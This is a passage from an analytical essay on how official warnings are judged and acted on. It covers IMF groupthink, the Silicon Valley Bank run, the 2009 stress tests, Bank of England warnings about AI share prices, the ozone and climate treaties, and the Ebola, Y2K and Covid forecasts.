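Rajan's position at the IMF did not make the institution more cautious. In February 2011, its Independent Evaluation Office published a review of the Fund's work in 2004–07. The review's summary, *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011), describes the Fund's main message as overconfident. As late as the summer of 2008, managers believed that the United States had "avoided a hard landing", according to a news report reproduced in Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011).

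The evaluators blamed a high degree of groupthink and a general belief that large, rich economies were unlikely to have a major crisis. They also described "intellectual capture", in which staff absorbed the views of the authorities they were supposed to assess. VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama* notes that the Fund's views on the United States matched the Federal Reserve's even when strains in housing were visible.

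This was made worse because economists who followed whole economies worked in separate departments from specialists who followed banks, and neither group's models took much account of the other's findings. Staff also had more to lose by contradicting a powerful government or their own superiors than by repeating the common view. People are rarely punished for a mistake that all their colleagues made, which is also why Rajan expected fund managers to copy one another.

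The IMF also has reason to be cautious because naming a country as fragile may lead investors to pull their money out. In their reply to the evaluation, IMF (2011) staff promised to discuss vulnerabilities frankly, "at least in private" when they could not do so publicly. Such caution is reasonable for a country that could suffer a run, but it was a weaker excuse for reassuring the public in 2008, since the Fund could have said less.

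### Whether the warnings were good enough to act on

Kohn and others could fairly reply that somebody is always predicting a crash. If a serious crisis comes once in 20 years, a commentator who predicts one every January will be right once and wrong 19 times. On this view, Rajan was the one who happened to be right.

Rajan's warning was better than that, because he gave listeners a mechanism they could examine, much of which operated in 2008. But he did not mention a collapse in American house prices, and he called the probability small. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Raghuram Rajan* (2009), he says he never expected a crisis as severe as the one that came.

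He also gave no date, which matters a great deal to an investor. In December 1996 Greenspan asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high, and by Rajan's account he dropped the subject after protests from Congress and others. Prices rose for more than three years. Even when they hit bottom in October 2002, the S&P 500 index of large American companies was slightly higher than on the day Greenspan spoke.

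However, a regulator can act without knowing when a crisis will come. Suppose a rule on bonuses costs banks $1 billion a year and a crisis costs $1 trillion. By the cost-loss rule, the bonus rule is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by a tenth of a percentage point. Kohn's doubt that such a rule would work was therefore a more relevant objection than the lack of a date.

A published date for a bank run cannot stay correct. If depositors believed that a bank would fail on Friday, they would withdraw on Thursday, and those who foresaw that would withdraw on Wednesday. So the bank would fail as soon as people believed the forecast.

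### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank lent to and took deposits from young technology companies. About 94 percent of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank publicly announced a plan to repair its finances. The table combines dollar amounts from the Federal Reserve's review with times of day from *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023* (Kelly and Rose, 2025).

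| Date (2023, Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 March, 4:06 p.m. | The bank announces that it has sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wants to raise $2.25 billion from investors |
| 8 March, 4:30 p.m. | Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, announces that it is closing |
| 9 March | Customers ask Silicon Valley Bank for $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits |
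| 9–10 March, overnight | The bank tells supervisors that it expects to lose over $100 billion more that day |
| 10 March, 11:39 a.m. | Regulators close the bank |
| 10 March | Signature Bank loses 20 percent of its deposits and First Republic 14 percent |
| 12 March | Regulators close Signature and guarantee all deposits at both closed banks |

By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank's announcement was meant to reassure people, but it disclosed a definite loss and a plan to raise money that the bank did not yet have. FM magazine's *Social media-driven bank runs burden regulators with a bigger problem* (2023) reports that venture capital firms then advised the companies they had invested in to withdraw their cash. That was good advice for each company, but it emptied the bank. The chief executive, Greg Becker, asked clients to stay calm,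 but this gave them no reason to think that others would.

The bank's losses were real, so this was not a case of a rumour destroying a healthy bank. Kelly and Rose note that investors had been punishing banks tied to cryptocurrency and venture capital for months. They doubt that social media explains the speed of the run, because large depositors have for decades been able to move money by wire within hours. A public warning does not always cause a run. The *Financial Times* described the bank's bond problem on 22 February, and the run began two weeks later, after the bank itself confirmed a loss.

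Supervisors had been warning the bank in private. According to the Federal Reserve, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing a formal agreement that would have required changes, but the bank failed before they delivered it. As in the epidemic, the response lagged behind the warnings, and the supervisors' wish for consensus and more evidence lengthened the delay. The bank had also failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and its managers responded partly by making the tests' assumptions milder.

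The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work, and in March 2026 it hired an outside party to examine Silicon Valley Bank's failure, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026). The Fed's own account already shows the weakness of private warnings. They cannot start a run, but their recipients can put off acting because nobody outside knows about the warning. A private warning about a bank therefore needs a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

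### The 2009 stress tests

In early 2009 investors knew that large American banks would lose heavily on mortgages, but not which banks or how much. On 10 February the treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced that the government would test them, without explaining clearly what would happen to those that fell short. Share prices fell about 5 percent that day. The Treasury published the terms two weeks later. A bank that needed more capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or lenders suffer) would have six months to raise it from investors, and the government would cover any shortfall.

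The Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how the 19 largest banks would fare in a deep recession, and on 7 May 2009 they published the results for each bank by name. In such a recession, the 19 could lose about $600 billion over two years. Nine had enough capital, and the other ten needed $75 billion more between them, including $34 billion for Bank of America. Regulators had officially said that some of the country's biggest banks were short of capital, yet no run followed. All of the ten except GMAC, a car lender, raised what they needed from investors. GMAC took government money.

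Publishing the results without the promise of money would have shown depositors and lenders which banks to run from first. With the promise alone, investors would have had to guess how much each bank needed and who would pay. With both, someone with money in a weak bank could expect it to survive whatever other people did, which removes the reason to run in Diamond's example. Ten banks fell short, which also made the results more believable than if every bank had passed.

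Europe's bank tests of July 2010, by contrast, were too mild to be believable and offered little protection to anyone who trusted them. Regulators tested 91 banks and found that seven needed €3.5 billion in total. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Europe also had no common fund to support banks whose own governments were in difficulty.

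The American tests were not the only cause of the recovery. Share prices began to rise in March, two months before the results, and the Federal Reserve was buying bonds on a huge scale. Rajan told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that nobody knows exactly what worked, though he would credit the tests "coupled with the capital support".

### Official warnings about AI share prices

In October 2025 the Bank of England said that the risk of a sharp fall in markets had increased and that AI companies' share prices looked stretched. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, compared share prices with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. Days later the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said a crash would probably not endanger the wider financial system, because companies were not paying for AI with debt.

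That reassurance weakened during 2026. The Bank of England counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued by 1 October (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*). In November it estimated that bond issues by the largest technology companies would more than double to over $305 billion for the year, or 8 percent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, 2026, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*). Bondholders cannot demand their money back overnight, so this debt is less prone to runs than bank deposits, but the danger is greater if they bought the bonds with short-term loans.

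The Bank repeated its warning through the year. In July it added AI to its list of growing risks, according to The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026). On 1 October its governor, Andrew Bailey, said the boom could cause wider shocks if profits or productivity fell short. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that by early November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought linked shocks had become more likely.

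These warnings named no company and asked little of anyone, which made them safe to publish but hard to act on. The committee left the extra capital that British banks must set aside for bad times at 2 percent. In December 2025, two months after its first warning, it even lowered its estimate of the capital that banks need overall. The Bank may have had good reasons, since much of the AI lending happens outside British banks, but its actions gave little sign that its concern had grown.

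On 5 November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. The Bank shared two of those worries, so its warnings may have contributed to the fall, though investors had been hearing them for 13 months. Bailey repeated the warning on 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), and the Bank repeated it on 26 November. On 4 December the index stood at 24,187, Xinhua reported.

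The fall does not prove that the warnings were right. The Nasdaq has dropped by at least 10 percent from a peak in most of the past ten years, so a prediction of a fall with no date will usually come true soon. Even after the sell-off, the index was about 5 percent higher than on the day of the Bank's first warning in October 2025. A recovery would not prove the warnings wrong either, because the Bank said only that the risk had grown.

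The Bank was mainly concerned that losses on AI would spread to lenders and then to the rest of the economy. A fall in share prices does not show whether this is happening. Better evidence would be AI companies failing to refinance loans that fall due, or banks refusing credit to businesses unrelated to AI.

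## Turning a scientific warning into lasting limits: ozone and climate

The Bank of England's warnings about AI share prices required little action from anyone. Two warnings that scientists gave about the atmosphere in the 1970s required much more, because the remedy for both was to stop releasing gases that industry used every day. The ozone warning led within 13 years to a treaty that has since ended almost all the uses it covers. The climate warning has led to three treaties, but carbon dioxide emissions are higher than ever.

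### From a theory to a treaty

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foams because these gases do not burn, are not poisonous and react with almost nothing. CFC production nearly quadrupled in the 1960s, doubling about every five years. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in the journal *Nature* why the gases' stability was dangerous.

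1. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they stay in the air for 40 to 150 years and slowly drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light there splits them and releases chlorine.
3. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can go on to destroy thousands more.
4. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. With less of it, more radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

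Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would eventually rise to 10 to 30 times their level at the time. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, so the warning rested on chemistry alone. DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory unproven and promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health. The aerosol industry sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British scientist who dismissed the theory as a scare story.

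Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. Many shoppers switched to pumps and roll-on deodorants. Oregon passed the first ban in 1975, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps, but Britain and France, which had large CFC exporters, resisted.

Progress then stalled for several years, partly because the danger seemed to shrink. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone layer. Its estimate rose to 16.5 percent in 1979, then fell to 5–9 percent in 1982 and 2–4 percent in 1984. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, while the use of CFCs in refrigeration and foam kept growing. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem (WMO, 2025) but set no limits on CFCs.

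Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer above their station at Halley Bay was about a third thinner each October than in earlier decades. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors.

### What governments knew when they signed

The dates show that governments signed the treaty before scientists had established what caused the hole.

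| Date | Event | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | How CFCs could destroy ozone |
| May 1985 | Farman's team reports the Antarctic hole | A large loss of unknown cause |
| 16 September 1987 | 24 countries and the European Community sign the Montreal Protocol | |
| 30 September 1987 | Scientists release first results from research flights into the hole | Ozone was low where reactive chlorine was high |
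| March 1988 | An international panel led by NASA reports | CFCs were the main cause of the hole, and ozone had also thinned over the Northern Hemisphere |

In 1987, some scientists still thought that changes in air circulation or solar activity might explain the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators therefore agreed to leave the hole out of their deliberations. They may have kept it out of the formal case, but they and their governments had all heard of it. It is impossible to say whether they would have signed without knowing about it.

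The treaty was therefore a precaution, and a limited one. It required industrial countries to halve their production and use of five CFCs by 1999. The US Environmental Protection Agency had calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 85 percent to stop the gases from building up. If governments had not strengthened the treaty, the ozone layer would have kept thinning.

Luck also played a part, because industry had used chlorine compounds and bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that if industry had used bromine compounds instead, an ozone hole might have opened everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

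### Tightening the treaty

The Montreal Protocol requires a scientific review at least every four years. Members can then speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which binds all members without further ratification. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries comply. Two years later in Copenhagen, they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996.

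Manufacturers replaced the chemicals first with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none but are powerful greenhouse gases (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). In 2016, members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to cut HFCs as well.

By November 2026 members had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty. The amount of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third from its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The UN's most recent full assessment, from 2022, projects that if current policies continue, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 thickness by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These figures come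 from the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, more than 25 percent below the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds that kept cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chemical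 levels had been as high as in 2000.

Enforcement depends on measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan allowed scientists to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell within about a year of the report. No station was close enough to locate the source of the rest of the increase, and in November 2026 members of the Montreal Protocol failed to agree on how to run new stations in regions that lack them.

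The treaty also exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw materials, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent escapes. More is escaping, and *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

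### The climate warnings

Official warnings about the climate are older than the ozone theory. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers told him that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The UN's climate panel still gives 3°C as its best estimate. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote in the report's foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

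On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 percent confident that the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. His testimony made front-page news, and governments set up the UN's climate panel later that year. The three climate treaties since then have grown broader in membership, but none has set limits comparable to the Montreal Protocol's.

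| Treaty | What it asks for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UN Framework Convention, 1992 | Keep greenhouse gases at a safe level, with no binding limits | Nearly every country joined |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrial countries cut emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2008–12 | The United States never ratified it, and developing countries had no limits |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Each country sets its own target and renews it every five years, to keep warming well below 2°C | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026 |

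The Global Carbon Project, a network of researchers, estimated that fossil fuels and cement released about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, a record and about two-thirds more than in 1990. The European Union's Copernicus climate service found that 2024 was 1.6°C warmer than the late nineteenth century and 2025 was 1.47°C warmer. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century.

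### What Exxon's scientists forecast

Exxon, later ExxonMobil, had its own forecasts of global warming. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), collected every projection of global temperature that the company's scientists are known to have reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers. The company's scientists had produced 12 with their own models, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

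Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. Ten of the 16 (63 percent) matched the observed rate of warming within the margin of error. Several projections came from the same graph with different assumptions about emissions. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, ten of 12 (83 percent) matched. The average forecast was 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent forecasts of the period.

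They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than predicting no warming. ExxonMobil's own models averaged 72 percent, and Hansen's 1988 forecasts scored between 38 and 66 percent. Part of Hansen's error came from guessing future emissions. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) gives his forecasts a range of 28 to 81 percent when the scores allow for that. The scores therefore don't show that the company knew more than NASA, and it knew about as much as other scientists did.

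Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, so they have a stake in the result. But anyone can read the documents and check the temperature records they used, and the matching rate of 63 or 83 percent comes from counting. Some of the figures came from published papers, so they are also less secret than the phrase "what Exxon knew" suggests.

The company's public statements were very different. Its scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. He wrote this within the predicted range, but in 2007, two years after it ended, the company still called it "very difficult to determine objectively" how far humans were responsible. In 2013 another chief executive,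 Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes.

### How organised doubt worked

ExxonMobil was part of a wider effort. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, including an Exxon lobbyist, drafted a plan that defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science. The plan could succeed without persuading anyone that warming was false. Under the cost-loss rule, an even chance of serious harm justifies many precautions, but people will wait to take them if they think scientists must first settle an argument.

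Newspapers unintentionally exaggerated the scientific disagreement about climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that the causes were entirely natural. Reporters treat many subjects this way out of fairness, but here it made a small minority of scientists look like half the profession.

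An experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) shows how easily doubt can undo a message about scientific agreement. They asked 2,167 Americans what share of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing warming. People who read that 97 percent agreed raised their estimates by about 20 points, while people who read a petition whose organisers said that more than 31,000 scientists had rejected the idea lowered theirs by about nine points. When people read both, the two messages cancelled out almost completely. Warning readers in advance that some groups try to create an impression of disagreement preserved part of the gain from the 97 percent message.

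This gives doubt a great advantage in persuasion, even though most people trust climate scientists. That advantage alone does not explain why climate policy has lagged so far behind ozone policy. The CFC makers also spread doubt in the 1970s, and emissions remain high in countries where organised denial was much weaker than in the United States. Belief in climate change is now high in most of the 63 countries in the experiment on climate messages, so disbelief is probably no longer the main obstacle.

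### Why many people expect warming to stop too soon

People who accept the science can still underestimate the need for action. *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) opens with a contradiction in surveys of Americans, most of whom thought that climate change posed serious risks but also that large cuts in emissions could wait for more evidence.

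To find out why, they tested 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), most of whom had degrees in science, engineering or mathematics. The students read a short explanation taken from the UN panel's reports, including the fact that people were emitting about twice as much carbon dioxide as oceans and plants removed. They then saw a graph in which the amount of carbon dioxide in the air changed gradually and levelled off by 2100, and had to draw the emissions that would produce it.

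The task needs no calculation. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air like water in a bathtub. If the tap adds ten litres a minute and the drain removes five, the tub gains five litres a minute, and the water keeps rising as long as the tap runs faster than the drain. To hold the level of carbon dioxide steady, emissions therefore have to fall until they equal removals. Yet 84 percent of the students drew something impossible, and nearly two-thirds drew emissions that stayed above removals while the level in the air held steady.

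Most of them seem to have copied the shape of the curve for carbon dioxide in the air, drawing emissions that rose and levelled off as it did. Sterman and Booth Sweeney also found that many people expected temperatures to peak as soon as emissions did. These beliefs make waiting look safe, because if temperature followed emissions at once, a government could let the world warm until the damage became serious and then reverse it. But even halving emissions would stop the rise in carbon dioxide only for a while, because oceans and plants absorb less as they come closer to balance with the air.

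One test of MIT students cannot show how the general public would do, though there is little reason to expect other people to do better. Sterman (2011), in *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World*, argues that the UN panel needs to learn how people picture the climate system before it can explain the risks to them. A warning about any gas that accumulates could at least include the bathtub analogy and say how far emissions must fall.

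CFCs also accumulate in the atmosphere, and there is no reason to think the public understood this better than it did for carbon dioxide. The error did less harm with CFCs because the treaty's goal soon became a complete phase-out, which works whether or not voters understand why. The Kyoto Protocol's 5 percent cut in emissions could sound like a solution to someone who expects the air to clear as soon as emissions stop growing.

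### Why ozone went better

The two problems differed in many ways at once, which makes it easy to credit any of them.

| | Ozone in 1987 | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies, with DuPont making about a quarter of all CFCs | 57 companies and state producers, whose fuels and cement account for about 80 percent of recent fossil emissions |
| What depended on the product | Cooling, foams and cleaning electronics | About four-fifths of the world's energy |
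| Substitutes | Ready for spray cans, years away for refrigerators | Ready for electricity and cars, much less so for steel, cement and long flights |
| Harm people could picture | Skin cancer | Heat, floods and failed harvests, often far away |
| Who gained from limits | Mostly companies that already made CFCs | Mostly new companies, such as makers of solar panels and batteries |
| Penalty for staying outside the treaty | No trade in CFCs with members | None |
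| How limits tighten | By a vote that binds every member | Each country decides for itself |

HFCs help to separate these explanations because they are a climate problem that governments handled with the ozone treaty. They cause the same distant warming as carbon dioxide, and they do not thin the ozone layer or cause skin cancer. In 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, fast enough to double every five to seven years. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, whose cuts should prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

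So a treaty can work without a personal and visible harm. The risk of skin cancer probably did help in the United States, where shoppers gave up spray cans before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. President Reagan, who had had skin cancers removed, backed strong limits over the objections of some of his advisers. But British and French people faced the same risk, and their governments resisted limits for years. Campaigners against other threats can also name a harm to the listener's own body, but only if the threat happens to cause one.

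Ozone and climate differ more in what customers would lose than in the number of producers. Fossil fuels also come from a fairly small group of companies, so a treaty could in principle regulate them at the source, as Montreal did. But CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and a family could keep its refrigerator with a different gas inside. It was luck too that the problem was this small, and probably the most important piece of luck. HFCs had the same advantage. The Ozone Secretariat says substitutes already existed for many uses, which made a schedule of production cuts more suitable than the climate treaties' approach of limiting emissions.

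When countries agreed to limit ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, substitutes were only partly available. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could have replacements ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and large-scale production began around 1990. Similarly, solar panel prices fell by about 90 percent during the 2010s, after Germany and other countries had guaranteed buyers for the electricity. Governments can repeat this by promising a market while a replacement is still expensive, though this does not ensure that a good replacement exists.

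Some Europeans suspected that DuPont supported limits to sell its more expensive replacements. In September 1986 an American industry group to which it belonged did endorse international limits, which would also hold back DuPont's foreign competitors. But profit does not explain why DuPont changed its position in March 1988. On 4 March its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The NASA-led panel published its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial interests can hardly have changed in those 20 days, so the evidence must have mattered, perhaps together with its 1975 promise. The prospect of selling replacements made that promise much cheaper to keep. Oil companies have no such prospect, because their reserves lose value if people stop burning oil. Governments could give existing companies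 a share in the replacement business, but only where the companies' skills carry over, as with drilling for geothermal heat.

Trade penalties are easier to copy. A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol soon could not buy CFCs from members, who made nearly all of them. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had both threatened to restrict trade and created the fund, so it is hard to tell how much the threat mattered compared with the money. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, with $360 million of it new and the rest left over from earlier years. In January 2026 the European Union began to charge for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and a few other goods, a similar penalty on a smaller scale. It will put less pressure on other countries than the CFC rules did unless other large markets adopt something like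 it.

The Montreal Protocol's rules for tightening limits can be copied most directly, but they are not enough. The Paris Agreement also has regular reviews, and each new target is supposed to be stronger than the last. But a country can miss or abandon its Paris target without penalty, while the Montreal Protocol has a binding schedule, a trade ban and regular measurements of the air. Governments accepted that schedule when it only required them to cut five chemicals by half, and by the time it required a full phase-out, their companies were already building factories for the replacements.

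## Judging afterwards whether a warning was right

Successful prevention often makes the original warning look exaggerated, which is known as the preparedness paradox. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering, and most people never noticed that it had thinned, so they could easily conclude that it was never in much danger.

A warning usually forecasts what will happen if nobody acts, and that outcome can't be observed once people do act. Suppose a forecaster expects 100,000 deaths without new measures, the government introduces measures, and 10,000 people die. The forecast may have been right and the measures prevented 90 percent of the deaths, or the forecast may have been ten times too high and the measures did nothing. The death toll fits both explanations, and scoring the forecast against it would penalise forecasters when people act on their warnings.

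Other evidence can help separate the explanations. Places that did not act show roughly what would have happened elsewhere without action. Some forecasters also publish a forecast that assumes certain measures, which anyone can score if people take them. Measures also take time to work, so growth during that delay is close to what it would have been without them.

### The Ebola projection of September 2014

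In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. The paper used data up to late August, when cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone together were doubling about every 20 days. It projected that, without more interventions or changes in behaviour, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported ones. The West African epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017).

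The final count is best compared with the projection of 550,000, since both figures are for reported cases. The projection was 19 times the final count, a gap of just over four doublings, or about 12 weeks of growth. But it was conditional, and Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the measures then starting made their higher figures "very unlikely". They also suggested that limiting projections to about three months might be wiser, although theirs ran nearly five months past their data. The model had predicted mid-September's case counts to within 9 percent, but that test covered less than one doubling, compared with seven for the January projection.

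For Liberia, the gap can be divided into parts. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, reran the same model with data up to mid-November.

| Liberia | Cases by 31 October 2014 |
|---|---|
| September projection, without further measures | about 23,000 |
| Later run of the model, with nobody isolated after 23 September | about 15,300 |
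| Reported | 6,525 |

By this estimate, treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented about 9,100 cases, a little over half of the gap. The other 7,700 or so are the difference between the two runs of the model, which the response does not explain. If that error had kept compounding, the January projection would have been about two and a half times too high even if nobody had responded. The true error may have been larger, because the CDC took part in the response it was evaluating and the later run also assumed exponential growth.

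Separating the effects of the official response from those of people's own precautions is harder, because families who buried their dead safely were often following advice from health teams. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* describes simulations of one Liberian county with the extra treatment beds but no change in behaviour. Half of them predicted at least 13,411 cases there by 1 November, twice as many as the whole country had reported. The model fitted the data only when it included a gradual rise in public awareness.

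The model also assumed exponential growth, but the local outbreaks grew more slowly. Chowell and colleagues explain that this was partly because Ebola spread mostly within families. In the Guinean district of Guéckédou, where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large intervention. Modellers could not see this in September because the district data became public only in November.

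One forecast that assumed action can be compared more directly with what happened. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* cites its best case, assuming much stronger control efforts, as 40,000 cases in Liberia's Montserrado county alone. Control efforts did become much stronger, and all three countries together reported fewer than 40,000 cases.

The CDC believes its projection helped prevent the outcome it described. *Ebola in West Africa*, the agency's own account, calls the model "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the response, and Chowell and colleagues also think such estimates were probably a catalyst. But President Obama announced the American military mission on 16 September, ten days before the CDC published the projection, though officials may have seen the figures earlier. *The New York Times* later reported that the 11 treatment units the American military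 built in Liberia had treated only 28 Ebola patients, so other people's work must account for most of the response's effect. The January figure was too high, but the warning was still justified because cases were doubling every 20 days and treatment units were already full.

### The year-2000 computer fault

Many old programs stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900 instead of 2000. Everyone faced this danger on the same day after very different amounts of preparation, though it did not grow exponentially. The lowest estimates of worldwide spending on repairs were about $300 billion. Few serious failures followed, though a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

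Italy, Russia and South Korea started late on the Y2K bug and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but had no noticeably worse problems. In the United States, about 1.5 million small businesses had reportedly done nothing to prepare. On 3 January 2000, the first working day of the year, the US Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

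Much of the extra work was probably unnecessary, especially in small firms, but the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had done any. Firms that spent nothing still used software that its makers had corrected, and they relied on banks and power companies that had repaired their own systems. They also tended to depend less on old, custom-written programs. A fairer comparison would be between two similar banks, only one of which did the work, but large banks did the work.

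Programmers had a test that epidemiologists lack. They could copy an unrepaired system, set its clock to 1 January 2000 and see what failed. Some systems failed, so the fault was real. Testing a random sample of ordinary office computers in 1997 could have shown how many needed repair before most organisations had paid for repairs.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths in England

People also make claims about what would have happened if a government had acted sooner. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) states that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020, a week before the real one, would have meant about 23,000 (48 percent) fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

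The estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021), by Knock, Whittles and colleagues, including Neil Ferguson. They reached it in three steps.

1. They built a model of infection in each of England's seven health service regions, including care homes and hospitals, and fitted it to deaths, admissions, test results and antibody surveys. In the model, the trend in transmission could change only on dates when policy changed.
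2. They moved the lockdown a week earlier and ran the model again.
3. They compared the deaths up to 1 July.

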